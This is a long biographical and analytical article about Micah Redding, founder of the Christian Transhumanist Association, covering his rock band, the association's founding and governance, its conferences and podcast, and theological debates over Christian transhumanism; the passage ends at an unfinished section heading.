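# Micah Redding, founder of the Christian Transhumanist Association: life and work

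## Who is Micah Redding, and what did he do before 2013?

Micah Redding is an American software developer and writer. He founded the Christian Transhumanist Association (CTA), a non-profit in Tennessee, and has been its executive director since the state recognised it in May 2014. He also hosts its Christian Transhumanist Podcast. ReligionLink's *Micah Redding* lists him as a source for journalists covering religion and technology, under headings including artificial intelligence and medical ethics. For much of the 2000s, he was a singer and guitarist in a rock trio with two of his brothers.

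Transhumanism is the view that people should use science and technology to go beyond present human limits such as disease, ageing and death. Christian transhumanism is the view that doing so can be part of the Christian calling to heal and renew the world. The combination surprises people on both sides because, as Redding (2015) wrote in *Why I became a Christian Transhumanist*, "hard-core atheists" have mostly defined transhumanism.

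The Christian Transhumanist Association's *Notes For Researchers On Christian Transhumanism* define transhumanism a little differently, as "the ethical use of science and technology to transform the human condition", and Christian transhumanism as the same thing "as exemplified by discipleship of Christ". Because the definition includes the word "ethical", someone who thinks it wrong to remake human beings with technology can hardly use it to state that objection.

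A similar group, the Mormon Transhumanist Association (MTA), preceded Redding's. It dates from 2006 and, by Redding's count, had over 500 members in 2015. One of its founders, the technologist and philosopher Lincoln Cannon, later joined the CTA's board.

Information about Redding's life before 2013 comes mainly from short biographies that his association and various hosts have published, and from newspaper pieces about the band. The biographies repeat one another. The newspaper pieces are livelier and include dates, but they contain little about religion and nothing about transhumanism.

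### A preacher's son

Redding comes from the area around Charleston, West Virginia. *The Redding Brothers*, a page on Sonicbids, where musicians advertise to concert bookers, collects press cuttings about his band. The cuttings give his age as 23 in both mid-November 2004 and mid-October 2005, so he was born in the autumn of 1981.

Micah Redding's father preached in the Church of Christ, according to *Executive Director*, the page on which the Christian Transhumanist Association's board introduced Redding as its first director. The Churches of Christ are self-governing Protestant congregations, most common in the American South, that base their faith and practice on the New Testament alone and traditionally sing without instruments. They grew out of the Stone-Campbell Movement, a nineteenth-century effort to reunite Christians by going back to the Bible. The association's wiki page *Micah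 Redding* links to a note on that movement which stresses its "theological minimalism" and its debt to empiricism. A boy in that tradition would have grown up arguing from the Bible, and Redding's later talks draw on it constantly.

Redding came from a large family that moved around. Charles Tutt, a West Virginia musician who wrote about the band in December 2005, counted eleven Reddings, including the parents. When the Gazz, a Charleston blog, asked the brothers in October 2005 whether they had gone to high school in West Virginia, they said they had been out of state, "living in Tulsa, Seattle, Nashville, etc." The Sonicbids file includes both pieces and a review from Washington state that places the family in Marysville, north of Seattle. None of them dates the moves. Redding evidently still associated himself with Tulsa years later, since the description of Coffeepot Fellowship's podcast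 *Coffee with Micah Redding* (2018) has him coming "from many places including Tulsa, Oklahoma".

He was the fourth generation of his family to graduate from what the Christian Transhumanist Association calls a small Christian university. The biographies do not name the school. The Shoreline Ebbtide, a student newspaper near Seattle, reported that he graduated "in May", shortly before the band recorded its first disc, so the year was 2003. AI and Faith's *Micah Redding*, a profile from an organisation that brings religious thinkers into debates on AI ethics, lists his degree as a BS in computer science.

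The same profile lists a much later degree, an MSc in Philosophy, Science and Religion from the University of Edinburgh. Redding was still "currently pursuing" it when the theologian Ted Peters introduced him in Patheos' *Religious Transhumanism 4. Evangelical?* (2023). That page is dated July 2023 but describes a book published in 2022 as forthcoming, so Peters probably wrote the text a year or more earlier. By then Redding had led the association for most of a decade. He had started it as a programmer and musician with no advanced degree on record in theology or philosophy.

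### The Redding Brothers

Micah played guitar in the band, Josiah played bass and keyboards, and Gabriel, the youngest, played drums. All three sang and wrote songs. The Huntington Herald-Dispatch reported in 2004 that Micah got his guitar playing from his father and grandfather.

The band's start date depends on whether one counts the first songs, the trio's formation or the public debut. Two local notices of a 2006 concert trace the songwriting to 1995, when Micah was 13 or 14. The Ebbtide dates it to 1996, when friends dared the brothers to write a song and they wrote three. It also reports that they averaged three songs a day "for years", which would be more than a thousand a year and is probably a boast. The Herald-Dispatch reports that the brothers went public in August 2003, while according to Last.fm, a music site, the trio formed outside Seattle early that year. A release from the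 band's own label places the first shows in coffeehouses around Charleston and Huntington. The brothers were promoting themselves as a local act in two parts of the country, and each account of the band's origins suited its audience.

In 2003 the brothers recorded *Rough Draft*, a five-song EP, in a basement with T-shirts padding the walls and Micah's mattress propped up as a sound barrier. Micah based the lead track, "Mr. Rogers", on the children's television host's theme tune after someone in a coffee shop told him he sounded like Rogers. The Bellingham Herald found the EP "well-executed, well-sung" but less interesting than the story behind it. A second EP, *Sneak Peek*, followed in 2004, and in October of that year the band won $200 in a battle of the bands at the Huntington Mall.

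Their first full album, *Wisdom from the Green Shag Carpet*, came out in 2005 on Brick & Stone Records, a label the brothers had set up. Josiah told the Gazz that they wanted more control over their careers. Micah advised other musicians not to worry about what the music industry "is supposed to be like", and to find the people they identified with and give them what they wanted. He took a similar approach to the association some years later, looking for interested people before setting up an institution.

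By October 2005 Micah was living in Nashville while his brothers ran things from the family's hillside home in Scott Depot, West Virginia. The rest of the band followed early in 2006, after a farewell concert in a local cinema, with a tenth of the proceeds going to a homeless shelter. Micah told the Charleston Gazette that they moved because Nashville was a good place to tour from and he knew a lot of people there from college, not to get a record deal.

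Tutt, who played some gospel himself, wrote that the brothers were "rocking God's words" even though they might not quote the Bible directly. The Gazz reviewer was reminded of Nirvana by the same album and noted some deeply introspective lyrics, but did not mention faith.

The band released its second album in March 2007, with a concert at the Charleston Civic Center that raised money for the Heifer Project, a charity that gives livestock to poor communities. The band's biography on Sonicbids also claims that it wrote, recorded and released 53 songs in a single year. This roughly matches Last.fm's description of a "Song of the Week" podcast, for which the brothers released a new song every Saturday at midnight for a year.

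The Mormon Transhumanist Association's later biography, *Micah Redding*, describes his career "as a rock musician for eight years", and the notes to a podcast interview, Future Grind's *Micah Redding on Christian Transhumanism*, repeat the figure. It looks accurate for his time as a performing musician if the count begins with the public launch in 2003, which would put the end around 2011. The discography on Sonicbids supports this reading, since it announces a third album for 2010. In 2006 the band was already advertising more than ten years of songwriting, so the eight years leave out his teenage years.

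The Christian Transhumanist Association's *The Leadership Team* says that Redding travelled to Tahrir Square in Cairo during the Arab Spring and to Afghanistan during the war. Sources other than his later biographies give some support for the Afghanistan trip. In March 2007 the Charleston Gazette reported that the band was due to play for American troops in the Middle East that summer, after months of clearance in Washington, and the band's biography later described a tour "from Afghanistan to Kuwait". The newspaper announced the trip beforehand but did not cover the tour itself, so the evidence for the Afghan leg is still the band's own account.

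The Tahrir Square story has no such backing. It appears only in his association's biography, which doesn't explain what took him to Egypt. The "high-speed pursuit of a spy plane" on the Mormon Transhumanist Association's page calls for the same caution, since the page gives no date or place. These stories matter little to his ideas, but they show how he and his hosts like to present him. Patrick's *Micah Redding*, a podcast summary, mentions "inadvertent brushes with world events".

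### Software and teaching

Nearly every biography of Redding puts his software career first, but it is the part of the record with the least detail. The Christian Transhumanist Association says that he worked with startups on difficult business and technical problems in mobile and web projects. He drew on the open source community, where programmers share their code freely, and on agile development, in which teams build software in short cycles and change the plan as users respond. His biographers name no employer, client or product, and don't say when the work began or whether he did it alongside the band.

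The projects led Redding to create classes, lectures and podcasts for business leaders who had to work with software teams but did not understand what the programmers were doing. This was translation work, and he would soon describe his religious project as translation too.

In Nashville he also helped organise conversations among Christians, atheists, Buddhists, Baha'is and Muslims, worked for several years on a large annual charity walk, and coordinated art festivals and public discussions about technology and the future. These details too come from the association's page, and they are plausible because they are ordinary. He therefore had some practice in bringing together people who disagreed by the time he founded an organisation.

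### How he came to transhumanism

Redding has said that he has identified as a transhumanist "since the mid-90s", when he would have been a young teenager. He gave his fullest early account in *Transhumanism and the Christian Story* (Redding, 2012), a talk at the MTA's conference in April 2012. He recalled that he was "thrilled" when he first learned about humanism, because someone had taken the core of Christianity and packaged it for a secular world. He felt the same way when he discovered transhumanism a little later. He was then shocked to find that most transhumanists were not religious and thought the two outlooks incompatible.

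According to the Christian Transhumanist Association's history, Redding and Neal Locke, who later joined its board, read Frank Tipler's *The Physics of Immortality* when it came out in 1994 and became Christian transhumanists.

Tipler, a mathematical physicist at Tulane University, argued that intelligent life could spread throughout the universe and steer it into a final collapse, the "Omega Point". There, the energy and information available to life would grow without limit. He identified this end state with God and held that it could resurrect everyone who has ever lived.

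Tipler's *The Omega Point as Eschaton*, a paper for the journal *Zygon*, assumed that thinking is a purely physical process and that the personality dies with the brain. No soul survives to rejoin a body, so life at the end of time would have to use technology to rebuild the dead from information about the past. According to the summary in the Christian Transhumanist Association's *Omega Point Theory*, full information about the history of the universe becomes available, which allows for the resurrection of the dead. The theory offered a mechanism for resurrection to Redding, a preacher's son who already believed that the dead would rise bodily. However, it requires the universe to stop expanding and collapse, and in 1998 astronomers reported that the expansion is speeding up.

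The claim that the book turned Redding into a transhumanist at 13 comes from the organisation he runs, so it is not independent of his own memory, and his 2012 talk does not mention Tipler. However, the Redding Brothers' March 2007 album has the same title as the book, *The Physics of Immortality*. The newspapers that covered the album did not ask why, but the match is unlikely to be a coincidence, and it shows that the brothers were thinking about the book six years before Redding proposed an association. He stayed interested, and later interviewed Tipler for his podcast in Christian Transhumanist Association's *Frank Tipler & The End of the Universe* (2016).

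A contributor to The Millennial Star, a Mormon blog, also learned of transhumanists from Tipler's book before finding the MTA.

It is less clear whether Redding broke with the faith he grew up in. The podcast episode *Micah Redding* (March 2019) is subtitled "From Fundamentalist to Christian Transhumanist", which suggests a break. His own accounts describe more continuity. In the 2012 talk, he said transhumanism captured "the essence of what I valued most about my religion", and in the 2015 essay he presents his upbringing, "saturated in the Bible and Christian thought", as a credential. The two versions can both be true, since a person can drop a strict reading of the Bible and keep most of what he took from it. Redding has not set out in print which beliefs he gave up or when.

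Redding told the Mormon audience in 2012 that he had looked for people who were "really aggressively interested" in how spirituality and the future fit together, and had found very few until he came across them. He had opened by calling himself "the token non-Mormon", and the host corrected him, saying there were quite a few others. The next summer he publicly asked who might join a Christian counterpart.

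## How was the Christian Transhumanist Association founded, and what has he done as its director?

Redding began on 6 June 2013 by posting an online signup form for anyone who wanted to help found a Christian Transhumanist Association. He followed it with a "Call for Interest", which the Italian transhumanist writer Giulio Prisco publicised, and 24 people besides Redding signed a statement of interest. The association's history page dates the call to 7 July, but its wiki dates it to 7 June. June seems more likely, since the call would then have come a day after the form, but the history page gives the July date twice and neither source explains the discrepancy.

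The signers, who had answered an open invitation on the internet, included Lincoln Cannon of the MTA, Dorothy Deasy, and someone who signed only as "Snooz". Most signers do not appear again in the association's lists of members and officers, but five later served on its board or advisory council.

A discussion group opened on 1 November 2013, and members talked about its purpose and plans by email and video that winter. In one early statement, the group's purpose was "participating with God in the redemption, reconciliation, and renewal of the world". In another, the principle of action was Jesus's command to love God and one's neighbour.

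The association became a legal organisation in under seven weeks. Christopher Benek, a Presbyterian minister, joined the discussion on 29 March 2014. On 3 April the group decided to form a task force, and on 11 April Redding, Benek and Deasy met by video and agreed to seek legal recognition. Tennessee recognised the association on 15 May, with Redding as executive director, Benek as chair, Deasy as secretary and Emily Redding as treasurer.

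The association adopted bylaws that July and applied in January 2015 for 501(c)(3) status, which exempts a charity from federal income tax and lets donors deduct their gifts. The Internal Revenue Service granted it in December 2015.

### Who counts as the founder?

Benek gave a different account in his farewell as chair, the Christian Transhumanist Association's *Letter from Our Board Chair*. He wrote that he had called Redding to ask whether they might start the association together, and that he had intended from the start for Redding to be executive director. On its own, the letter suggests that the association was Benek's idea.

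The dates do not support that reading, because Redding's signup form went up almost ten months before Benek joined the discussion. But Benek may well have meant the legal organisation. The group had talked for five months without incorporating, and it set up a task force five days after he arrived. He probably prompted the group to incorporate. The association published his letter on its own site.

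Other uses of "founder" are looser. Waller's report for Baptist News Global, *Exploring incarnation* (2016), calls Redding the founder, as does the Christian Transhumanist Association's press release *Faith, Technology and the Future* (2018). The Mormon Transhumanist Association's biography of Redding, which accompanies his talk *The Urgent Need for Christian Transhumanism*, calls him "a founder". The Christian Transhumanist Association also describes Cannon as a founder. Cannon signed the 2013 statement and paid to join in the first membership drive, but he did not attend the task force's April meeting.

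Redding is therefore the founder in the sense that he proposed the association and gathered the first people. "Co-founder" is more accurate for the legal body, and the term applies equally to Benek and Deasy.

### How it works

The Christian Transhumanist Association has free members, who get the email list, and voting members, who pay and help choose the board. Voting members at first had only an advisory role, and in March 2015 they elected a five-person Membership Advisory Council, four of whom had signed the 2013 statement. The council merged with the board in July 2016. Benek and Deasy stepped down early in 2017, and that March the members filled all eight board seats in the first full election. After that, a few seats came up for election each year.

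Redding became chair in 2017 and remained executive director, a post the board had appointed him to. In 2020, he announced in *A New Era for the CTA* that future executive directors would be elected members of the nine-seat board and that he would stand for one of its three open seats. He wrote that he had always hoped for a "community-driven and democratic institution". He won a seat that March.

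The change gave the members a direct say over Redding, but he continued to chair the board that supervises his work. Benek had wanted him to serve for as long as the board "continued to be satisfied with his leadership", a safeguard that is weaker when the director leads the board. This arrangement is common in small charities, but it makes the members' vote the main check on him. The association's history lists the winners of each election without vote counts or losing candidates.

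His former bandmates helped. Josiah was among the first paying members, and Gabriel sat on the board from 2017 to 2019. Emily Redding, who has 20 years' experience in accounting, has been treasurer since the beginning.

### Size and money

The association opened to paying members in February 2015 with a month-long campaign, and about 14 people joined. Redding was directing a much smaller group than the MTA, which had hundreds of members.

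The association announced its first major donation, $1,200 to the Embrace Infant Warmer project, on 6 October 2015. The warmer looks like a baby-sized sleeping bag and keeps premature babies warm where hospitals lack equipment. Redding told Waller that the gift would help send warmers to Afghanistan and that it was "one of our first real actions as an organization". He chose it as a demonstration because hardly any Christian would oppose using a simple device to save newborns. The warmer is also very different from the brain implants and radical life extension that make transhumanism controversial. The association was still citing the gift as its first major action when it announced its 2021 board election, and its history records no later donation.

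Current membership and annual income are harder to establish. The Christian Transhumanist Association's *2023-09 CTA Board Meeting Minutes* (2023) refer to separate reports on both but include no totals. The sums in its records are small. The association charged $50 a head for its first conference, with some scholarships, and about 130 people came, including speakers, so ticket sales can't have brought in much more than $6,500. In 2023 the board budgeted $4,000 for a weekend retreat, three-quarters of it for lodging.

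### The Affirmation

The Christian Transhumanist Affirmation is the closest thing the association has to a creed. Redding worked on it for several months with the board and the advisory council, and they consulted academic theologians, pastors and lay members. In the association's post announcing it, also titled *The Christian Transhumanist Affirmation*, he described "many rounds of revisions" and called it a living document. He wanted an "open-ended expression of our spirit and intent" and did not ask for "legalistic agreement". The association opened it for public signature on 30 March 2016.

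The version that the Christian Transhumanist Association now publishes makes five points:

1. God's mission includes transforming and renewing creation, human beings included. Christ calls people to join in by working against illness, hunger, oppression, injustice and death.
2. Members seek to grow spiritually, physically, emotionally and mentally, as individuals and as communities, societies and a world.
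3. Science and technology express an impulse to explore that God gave to human beings, and they follow from humanity's creation in God's image.
4. The commands to love God and to love one's neighbour guide the members.
5. Deliberate use of technology, together with following Christ, can help people grow into their identity as humans made in God's image.

Churches have run hospitals and fed the hungry for centuries, so most of this would be uncontroversial in many congregations. The transhumanist element is the word "death", which the first point lists with hunger and illness as something for people to work against. Many Christians would say that Christ has defeated death, or will, and that no human programme could add to that. The text leaves open how far the work can go and names no technology. The association covers radical life extension in a separate draft statement.

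The Affirmation's theology is just as spare, with no mention of the Trinity, the resurrection or the authority of the Bible. This suits an organisation that describes itself as spanning all Christian traditions, and it allowed Latter-day Saints to sign, since their church rejects the Trinity of the historic creeds. Cannon, a Mormon, sat on the council that helped to draft it. Winyard (2020), in *Transhumanism*, argued that the Affirmation gives up theological substance. A David Winyard, almost certainly the same man, was one of the association's first paying members.

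In 2016, the fifth point of the Christian Transhumanist Association's *Christian Transhumanist Affirmation (2016)* said that technology, combined with following Christ, "will empower us to become more human". It now says that technology "can empower us to grow into our identity". The first version was a prediction, and it implied that people without the technology were less than fully human. The new wording claims less for technology, since it describes only a possibility, but it suits a Christian audience better because it treats human identity as something God has already given.

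At least one board member, Caleb Strom, wanted a firmer statement than the Affirmation. Strom, an evangelical and a doctoral student in planetary science, wrote *A Christian Transhumanist Confession*, which appears in the Christian Transhumanist Association's *News & Announcements about the CTA*. It opens by declaring that Jesus is the Son of God and that God is three co-equal persons. A Latter-day Saint could accept the first statement but would have trouble with the second. The association still asks people to sign the Affirmation rather than the Confession.

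### Humanity+ and the Nashville conferences

In July 2017 Humanity+, the international transhumanist organisation once called the World Transhumanist Association, added the CTA to its short list of affiliates. According to the CTA's announcement, *CTA affiliates with Humanity+*, the list already included the MTA, the cryonics provider Alcor and the SENS Research Foundation, which works on repairing the damage of ageing. The announcement mentions no money or duties, so the affiliation seems to have been mainly a form of recognition. Even so, Redding said a year later that some secular transhumanists did not consider him a "viable member of their community".

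He made that remark to Emily McFarlan Miller of Religion News Service, who covered the association's first conference, held on 25 August 2018 at Lipscomb University in Nashville. The school has ties to the Churches of Christ, in which Redding grew up. *Should we live to be 500?* (Miller, 2018) described an audience of believers and secular transhumanists. One atheist, Javier Irizarry, came on behalf of a society of Hispanic engineers because many of the people he represented were Christians and he wanted to know how to raise the subject with them.

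Redding had planned for some friction. "If we're not making you a little uncomfortable, we're probably not doing our job," he told Miller.

Redding chose Aubrey de Grey, an agnostic and co-founder of the SENS Research Foundation, as the keynote speaker. De Grey argued that ageing kills people slowly, after years of disease and dependence, and that it would be "a cardinal sin" not to work on defeating it. De Grey then joined Redding and Neal Locke, a Presbyterian pastor, on a panel about whether people should live to be 500. Locke told a joke about a man on a roof in a flood who turns away a truck, a boat and a helicopter because he trusts God to save him. After the man drowns, God tells him that he had sent all three. The joke suggests that if medicine is one way God rescues people, refusing it is not faith, but it doesn't settle whether living to 500 would be a rescue.

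The advance programme, the Christian Transhumanist Association's *Faith, Technology & The Future* (2018), covered more topics than the keynote. Redding was scheduled to explain what Christian transhumanism is. The Lutheran theologian Ted Peters would give the opening talk, on the promise and peril of technological hope, and Jeanine Thweatt, who had written a theological book on cyborgs, would join a panel on what it means to be human. Other sessions would address whether the rich would leave everyone else behind, how to reduce social inequality, and whether the world is a simulation. The folk musician Derek Webb would play songs from a concept album about AI.

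The first 100 people through the door were promised free nootropics, supplements sold as aids to thinking, from Thrivous, a company that Cannon runs.

The second conference, on 19 October 2019, was also held at Lipscomb and had two keynote speakers. Mike McHargue, a podcaster known as "Science Mike", had lost his faith and, by his account, found God again through science. Liz Parrish was billed as the first person to receive gene therapy to reverse ageing. The association's programme, *Science, Faith, Future*, also lists the theologian Ron Cole-Turner and Jim Stump of BioLogos, which argues that science and the Bible are in harmony.

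The programme included more academic work than the year before, some of which examined weak points. Seth Villegas, a doctoral student at Boston University, proposed to compare Christian and secular ideas of immortality over a hundred years, ten thousand years and an infinite span, and to ask what immortality is for. Braden Molhoek, an ethicist, asked which enhancements people ought to pursue. He suggested that people who see enhancement as a duty to help others will favour curing disease and reducing suffering, while those who see it as a personal freedom could choose almost anything.

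The conferences also helped Redding find board members. Lorenzo Barberis Canonico and Elias Kruger, both on the 2019 programme, won board seats in 2020 and 2021. Blaire Ostler, a former head of the MTA, spoke at the first conference and joined the CTA's board the following March.

### Since 2020

The association's history lists no conference after 2019. Since then, the association has worked on a smaller scale, through online discussions, essays, a course, and Redding's podcast. The Christian Transhumanist Association's *2023-02 CTA Board Meeting Minutes* (2023) record that 39 people took part in the course and that others had asked to join. Redding ran it with Jonathan Gunnell, an Australian engineer on the board.

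Minutes from that autumn show a volunteer board with more plans than people to carry them out. Seven members attended in September and five in October. They discussed a monthly public interview, a possible joint conference with the MTA and moderation of the Facebook group, though there was nothing to report on moderation. The Christian Transhumanist Association's *2023-10 CTA Board Meeting Minutes* (2023) repeat most of September's agenda word for word.

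Redding also told the board about a class on science and faith that he was teaching at his church, which wanted to expand it. He had learned that the material worked when he framed it as worship rather than as people "aggrandizing" themselves. Omar Reyes, a board member with a background in ministry, reported that evangelicals were wary of transhumanist ideas outside their comfort zones. Cannon worried instead that making transhumanism sound compatible with ordinary Christianity would reduce it to general human progress and lose the idea of human transformation. Redding has to manage both problems, which is difficult because transhumanists may be bored by the same message that reassures a church class.

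In 2024 Calvin Mercer, a religion professor who has written widely on transhumanism, was advising the association on its programmes, policies and plans, according to East Carolina University's page *Christian Transhumanist Association academic adviser*. Two board members, Kruger and Martha Bucaram, left that year.

Three people joined the board in 2025. Dustin Ashley, a writer with a divinity degree who used to edit a transhumanist news site, was new. Ryan Hogan, who signed the original statement in 2013, and Timothy Langer were returning after at least seven years away. The association's history records no elections after March 2022, so it is unclear how the three got their seats. According to the same history, Cannon left the board in 2022, but the leadership page still lists him.

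The board had wanted to hold a retreat in late October 2023, but that plan evidently fell through, because the Christian Transhumanist Association announced its first retreat for 16 to 18 October 2026, at a lodge on 300 wooded acres in Nunnelly, Tennessee, about an hour west of Nashville. In *The First Christian Transhumanist Retreat*, the association promised "fewer talks, more table" and gave the theme as "The Future and the Face of Christ". Topics ranged from AI and very long lives to a transhumanism "your grandmother can use". A bunk with meals cost $175, which donors had helped lower from $200, and the private rooms sold out while registration was still open.

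## How has he argued for Christian transhumanism in public, and how have other Christians answered?

Redding has made his case mostly in short conference talks and magazine essays. He also wrote a chapter for *The Transhumanism Handbook* (2019) and another, "Why Christian Transhumanism?", for a 2022 academic collection. He has hosted a podcast since 2015, though he mostly interviews guests.

### The podcast

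The first episode of *The Christian Transhumanist Podcast* came out on 6 July 2015. Redding and his co-host, Amy Gaskin, asked what transhumanism is, and over the next few weeks they discussed doomsday and life extension. Apple's listing also dates the show from 2015, but its copyright line starts in 2012. No episode is that old, so the earlier date may refer to Redding's other work.

Guests began to appear in October 2015, and interviews soon outnumbered the conversations with Gaskin. Redding interviewed theologians and biblical scholars as well as scientists and secular futurists. He talked to the technology writer Kevin Kelly in June 2016, to the physicist David Deutsch in July 2017 and to the New Testament scholar N. T. Wright in May 2018.

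The episodes have come out very unevenly. Of the 53, 43 were out by the end of July 2018, and two more followed in August 2020. The next came in April 2025, when the secular writer Jonathan Rauch argued that democracy needs Christianity. Episode 47, on miracles, followed in May. On 5 August 2026 Redding posted episodes 48 to 53 all at once, with guests including Lincoln Cannon and Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive a Neuralink brain implant.

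Some of the topics Redding picks show his position. An October 2016 episode, "Genesis vs The Babylonians", contrasted theosis with "playing god". Theosis is the old Christian teaching, strongest in Eastern Orthodoxy, that God means people to share in the divine life. The Wright interview suited Redding's position even better. According to the episode notes, Wright explained "why we don't want to go to Heaven" and pointed to medical technology as a sign of God's kingdom. Wright was a useful ally because many conservative Christians read him, but calling medicine a sign of the kingdom falls well short of endorsing transhumanism.

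Many of Redding's guests do not share his faith. Fewer are Christians who have attacked Christian transhumanism in print, and neither Russell Moore nor David Winyard, two of the best-known critics, has been a guest.

### Made in the image of a creator

Redding's talks and essays together make roughly this argument. God made a good physical world and intends to renew it. He also made human beings in his image, as creators, and gave them a part in the work. The resurrection of Jesus began the renewal, and his followers carry it on. Making tools is part of being human, so science and technology belong to the Christian mission. Critics have objected to nearly every step of this argument.

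In his 2012 talk, Redding started with ancient creation myths in which the gods, tired of their chores, made humans to do them. In Genesis, God instead makes people in his own image and tells them to fill the earth and subdue it. Redding took this to mean that people exist to share God's creativity. He traced the idea from Abraham, who walked into the wilderness seeking a future he couldn't see, to the early Christians. He called them "the first transhumanists" because Paul had told them there was neither Jew nor Greek, slave nor free, male nor female.

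He offered this as an alternative to superficial arguments that match religious and transhumanist ideas merely because they look alike. As an example of such an argument, he cited Erich von Däniken's comparison of Elijah's fiery chariot to a rocket launch.

The step from Paul is weak because he was writing about who belongs in the church, and the verse doesn't concern changing bodies or minds. Redding gave a better reason in his interview with Ted Peters for Patheos. He said that Genesis 1 presents God as a creator, and that people reflect that image by being "creative and relational", which brings responsibility as well as ability. He thinks that, according to Genesis, humans are here for jobs like deflecting a killer asteroid, which no other species on Earth can do.

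Moore, who then headed the Southern Baptist Convention's ethics commission, also started from the image of God but reached the opposite conclusion. He told Miller in 2018 that a society of Christian transhumanists made no more sense than "a carnivorous vegan society". Moore said the Bible begins with God making humanity in his image and goes on to God becoming human in Jesus, so transcending humanity contradicts the story "at every point". His quoted remarks are about the idea of such a society, not Redding's own arguments.

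Redding (2017) had already come close to an answer in *Christianity as Transcendent Humanism*, a talk about the ascension, the belief that Jesus rose into heaven in a human body. People had often suggested to Redding that Jesus must have discarded the body on the way up. The first Christians insisted that he kept it, Redding thought, because if Christ had to discard his body, humanity could not live up to God's purposes for it. He drew on Psalm 8, in which God puts everything under human feet, and on the letter to the Hebrews, which ranks Christ above the angels because he is human. On this view, nobody needs to stop being human, because humanity already has the highest place in creation. Peters noticed the same emphasis in the Affirmation, which hopes for people to become "more human" and not "posthuman".

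Moore's objection therefore works better against transhumanists who want to leave humanity behind than against Redding. It still raises a difficulty for him, because in 2012 he called humanity "fluid and dynamic and always changing", and if that is right, it is hard to say which changes would go too far. First Things' *The Impossibility of Christian Transhumanism* (2022), which is about the movement and names the association, raises harder cases than medicine, such as parents who alter their children's bodies or have children with only one biological parent. Neither of Redding's talks gives a rule for judging such cases.

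The 2017 talk ended with Deutsch's argument from physics that a human brain is at least a universal computer, able in principle to model any physical process, and that people can therefore come to understand anything that anyone can understand. Redding saw a similarity to Psalm 8 in this, and a basis for human equality, since whatever one mind can think another can learn. But Deutsch's claim sets aside limits of memory and processing power and doesn't address what people are for, so at most it makes the psalm sound less strange to a physicist.

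### Is transhumanism a new Gnosticism?

Some Christians accuse transhumanists of reviving Gnosticism, the teaching from the early Christian centuries that matter is evil and the soul must escape from it. In *Can Transhumanism lead us back to Orthodoxy?*, an essay for the magazine *Christ and Pop Culture*, Redding (2016) argued that American churches had themselves become Gnostic without noticing. He had grown up with songs like "This world is not my home" and with people who saw no point in protecting the environment because "it's all going to burn anyway".

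Redding wrote that historic Christianity teaches that the physical world is God's good creation. People who believe this will try to repair the world, whereas those who think matter is bad will try to escape it. Repair takes tools, so Redding treats science and technology as a natural outgrowth of being human. He pointed out that the Bible includes human inventions from its first chapters, and that Noah built the ark, a very large piece of technology, on God's orders.

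According to the essay, Redding studied the matter for himself as a teenager and came to believe in "resurrection instead of just immortality" and in working for the world's redemption instead of waiting to leave it. Around the same time, he met transhumanists who told him that, as a Christian, he must be against physical existence and indifferent to the poor. When he disagreed, they said he couldn't have read the Bible. He concluded that they had rejected Christianity "for being too Gnostic" and were trying to salvage the orthodox parts.

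That may well describe the people he met, but he doesn't say how many there were. He replies directly to the charge of Gnosticism by saying that Christianity sounds Gnostic to the secular world too. This is a fair point, but it doesn't refute the charge against transhumanists, since the charge could be true of both groups.

Winyard, an engineer who wrote his doctoral dissertation on Christianity and transhumanism, agrees with Redding that the risen body of Christ shows matter is good, but he doubts that transhumanists agree. He describes a movement in which people call brains "meat machines", hope to upload their minds to computers and would treat bodies as fashion accessories. This contempt for the body dates back at least to 1872, when the Victorian writer William Winwood Reade, quoted in Leithart's *Theistic Transhumanism* (2026), looked forward to beings who would pity their ancestors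 for "dwelling in vile bodies". Winyard and Leithart are describing secular thinkers, not Redding. Redding's argument holds up well for transhumanists who want to cure and strengthen bodies, but badly for those who hope to do without them.

### Who defeats death?

In *The Infinite Resurrection*, a talk to the MTA, Redding (2016) argued that Christianity is the religion of resurrection. Many people in the ancient world already believed in an immortal soul, but the apostles shocked their audiences by announcing that bodies would come back. He thought this belief gives ordinary meals, work and family life a worth of their own and makes death a real tragedy. It also gives everyone a stake in the same future, because the dead return to the world they left, while someone who expects their soul to leave for another realm has less reason to plant a tree that will bloom after they die.

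Redding then argued that Jews who believed in the resurrection expected it as a future event, but Christians believed it had begun with Jesus. He concluded that Christians had to see the resurrection as an "ongoing organic process" that spreads from Jesus through his followers to all humanity, leading to the end of death and the renewal of the whole cosmos. In his account, Christians join in when they heal the sick, feed the poor and free captives. He didn't mention technology in the talk, but if healing the sick is part of the resurrection, then so is medical research.

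Moore's second objection was that Scripture does explain how to transcend death, but "it's not through our own technological prowess", as he told Miller. Winyard argued that death is the consequence of sin, so a treatment for ageing would leave the cause untouched, and that salvation is God's work alone. He wrote that conflict between Christians and transhumanists "seems inevitable" because they differ over God, sin, death and salvation. Most of his article concerns secular transhumanists and the association's Affirmation. He mentions Redding in an endnote that traces the association's thin theology to the Churches of Christ.

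Winyard and Redding both rely on 1 Corinthians 15. Winyard quotes the verse in which the dead receive immortal bodies "in a moment, in the twinkling of an eye", which does not sound like a process people could assist. Redding quotes the chapter's end, where Paul tells his readers that their labour is not in vain. Paul describes a sequence, with Christ rising first and his people later, but he places the later stage at Christ's return. The chapter gives Redding good grounds for thinking that human work matters to the future God has planned, but much weaker grounds for thinking that it brings about the resurrection.

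Redding has two replies, one of them theological. In his 2017 talk, he argued that God "refuses to do his redemptive work" without human partners, and that when humanity failed in its part, God became human so that a human being could do it. This keeps Christ at the centre, as Winyard wants, while still allowing other people to take part.

The other reply is more modest. Ashcraft's *‘Christian transhumanist’ engages scientists about the future* sets Moore's objection beside remarks Redding made in a television interview. "I don't want us (humans) becoming God," Redding said, and he did not think these technologies amounted to "us becoming immortal" either. He wanted longer, healthier and more productive lives, and he noted that many hospitals are named after saints because Christians have long seen medicine as part of their mission.

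If that is all Redding means, he and Moore disagree less than it seems, since Moore generally thinks technology is good. But then technology would only postpone death, whereas the resurrection argument was supposed to connect human effort with ending it. None of these talks and interviews makes clear how far human effort is supposed to go toward ending death.

In Comment's *Don't Die?* (2026), Mark Roosien retold the story of Nikolai Fyodorov, a devout Orthodox librarian in nineteenth-century Moscow who taught that humanity's "common task" was to abolish death and use science to resurrect every ancestor, atom by atom. Redding stopped well short of that in his 2016 talk, though Tipler, whose book Redding read as a boy, did not.

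### Technology as part of the mission

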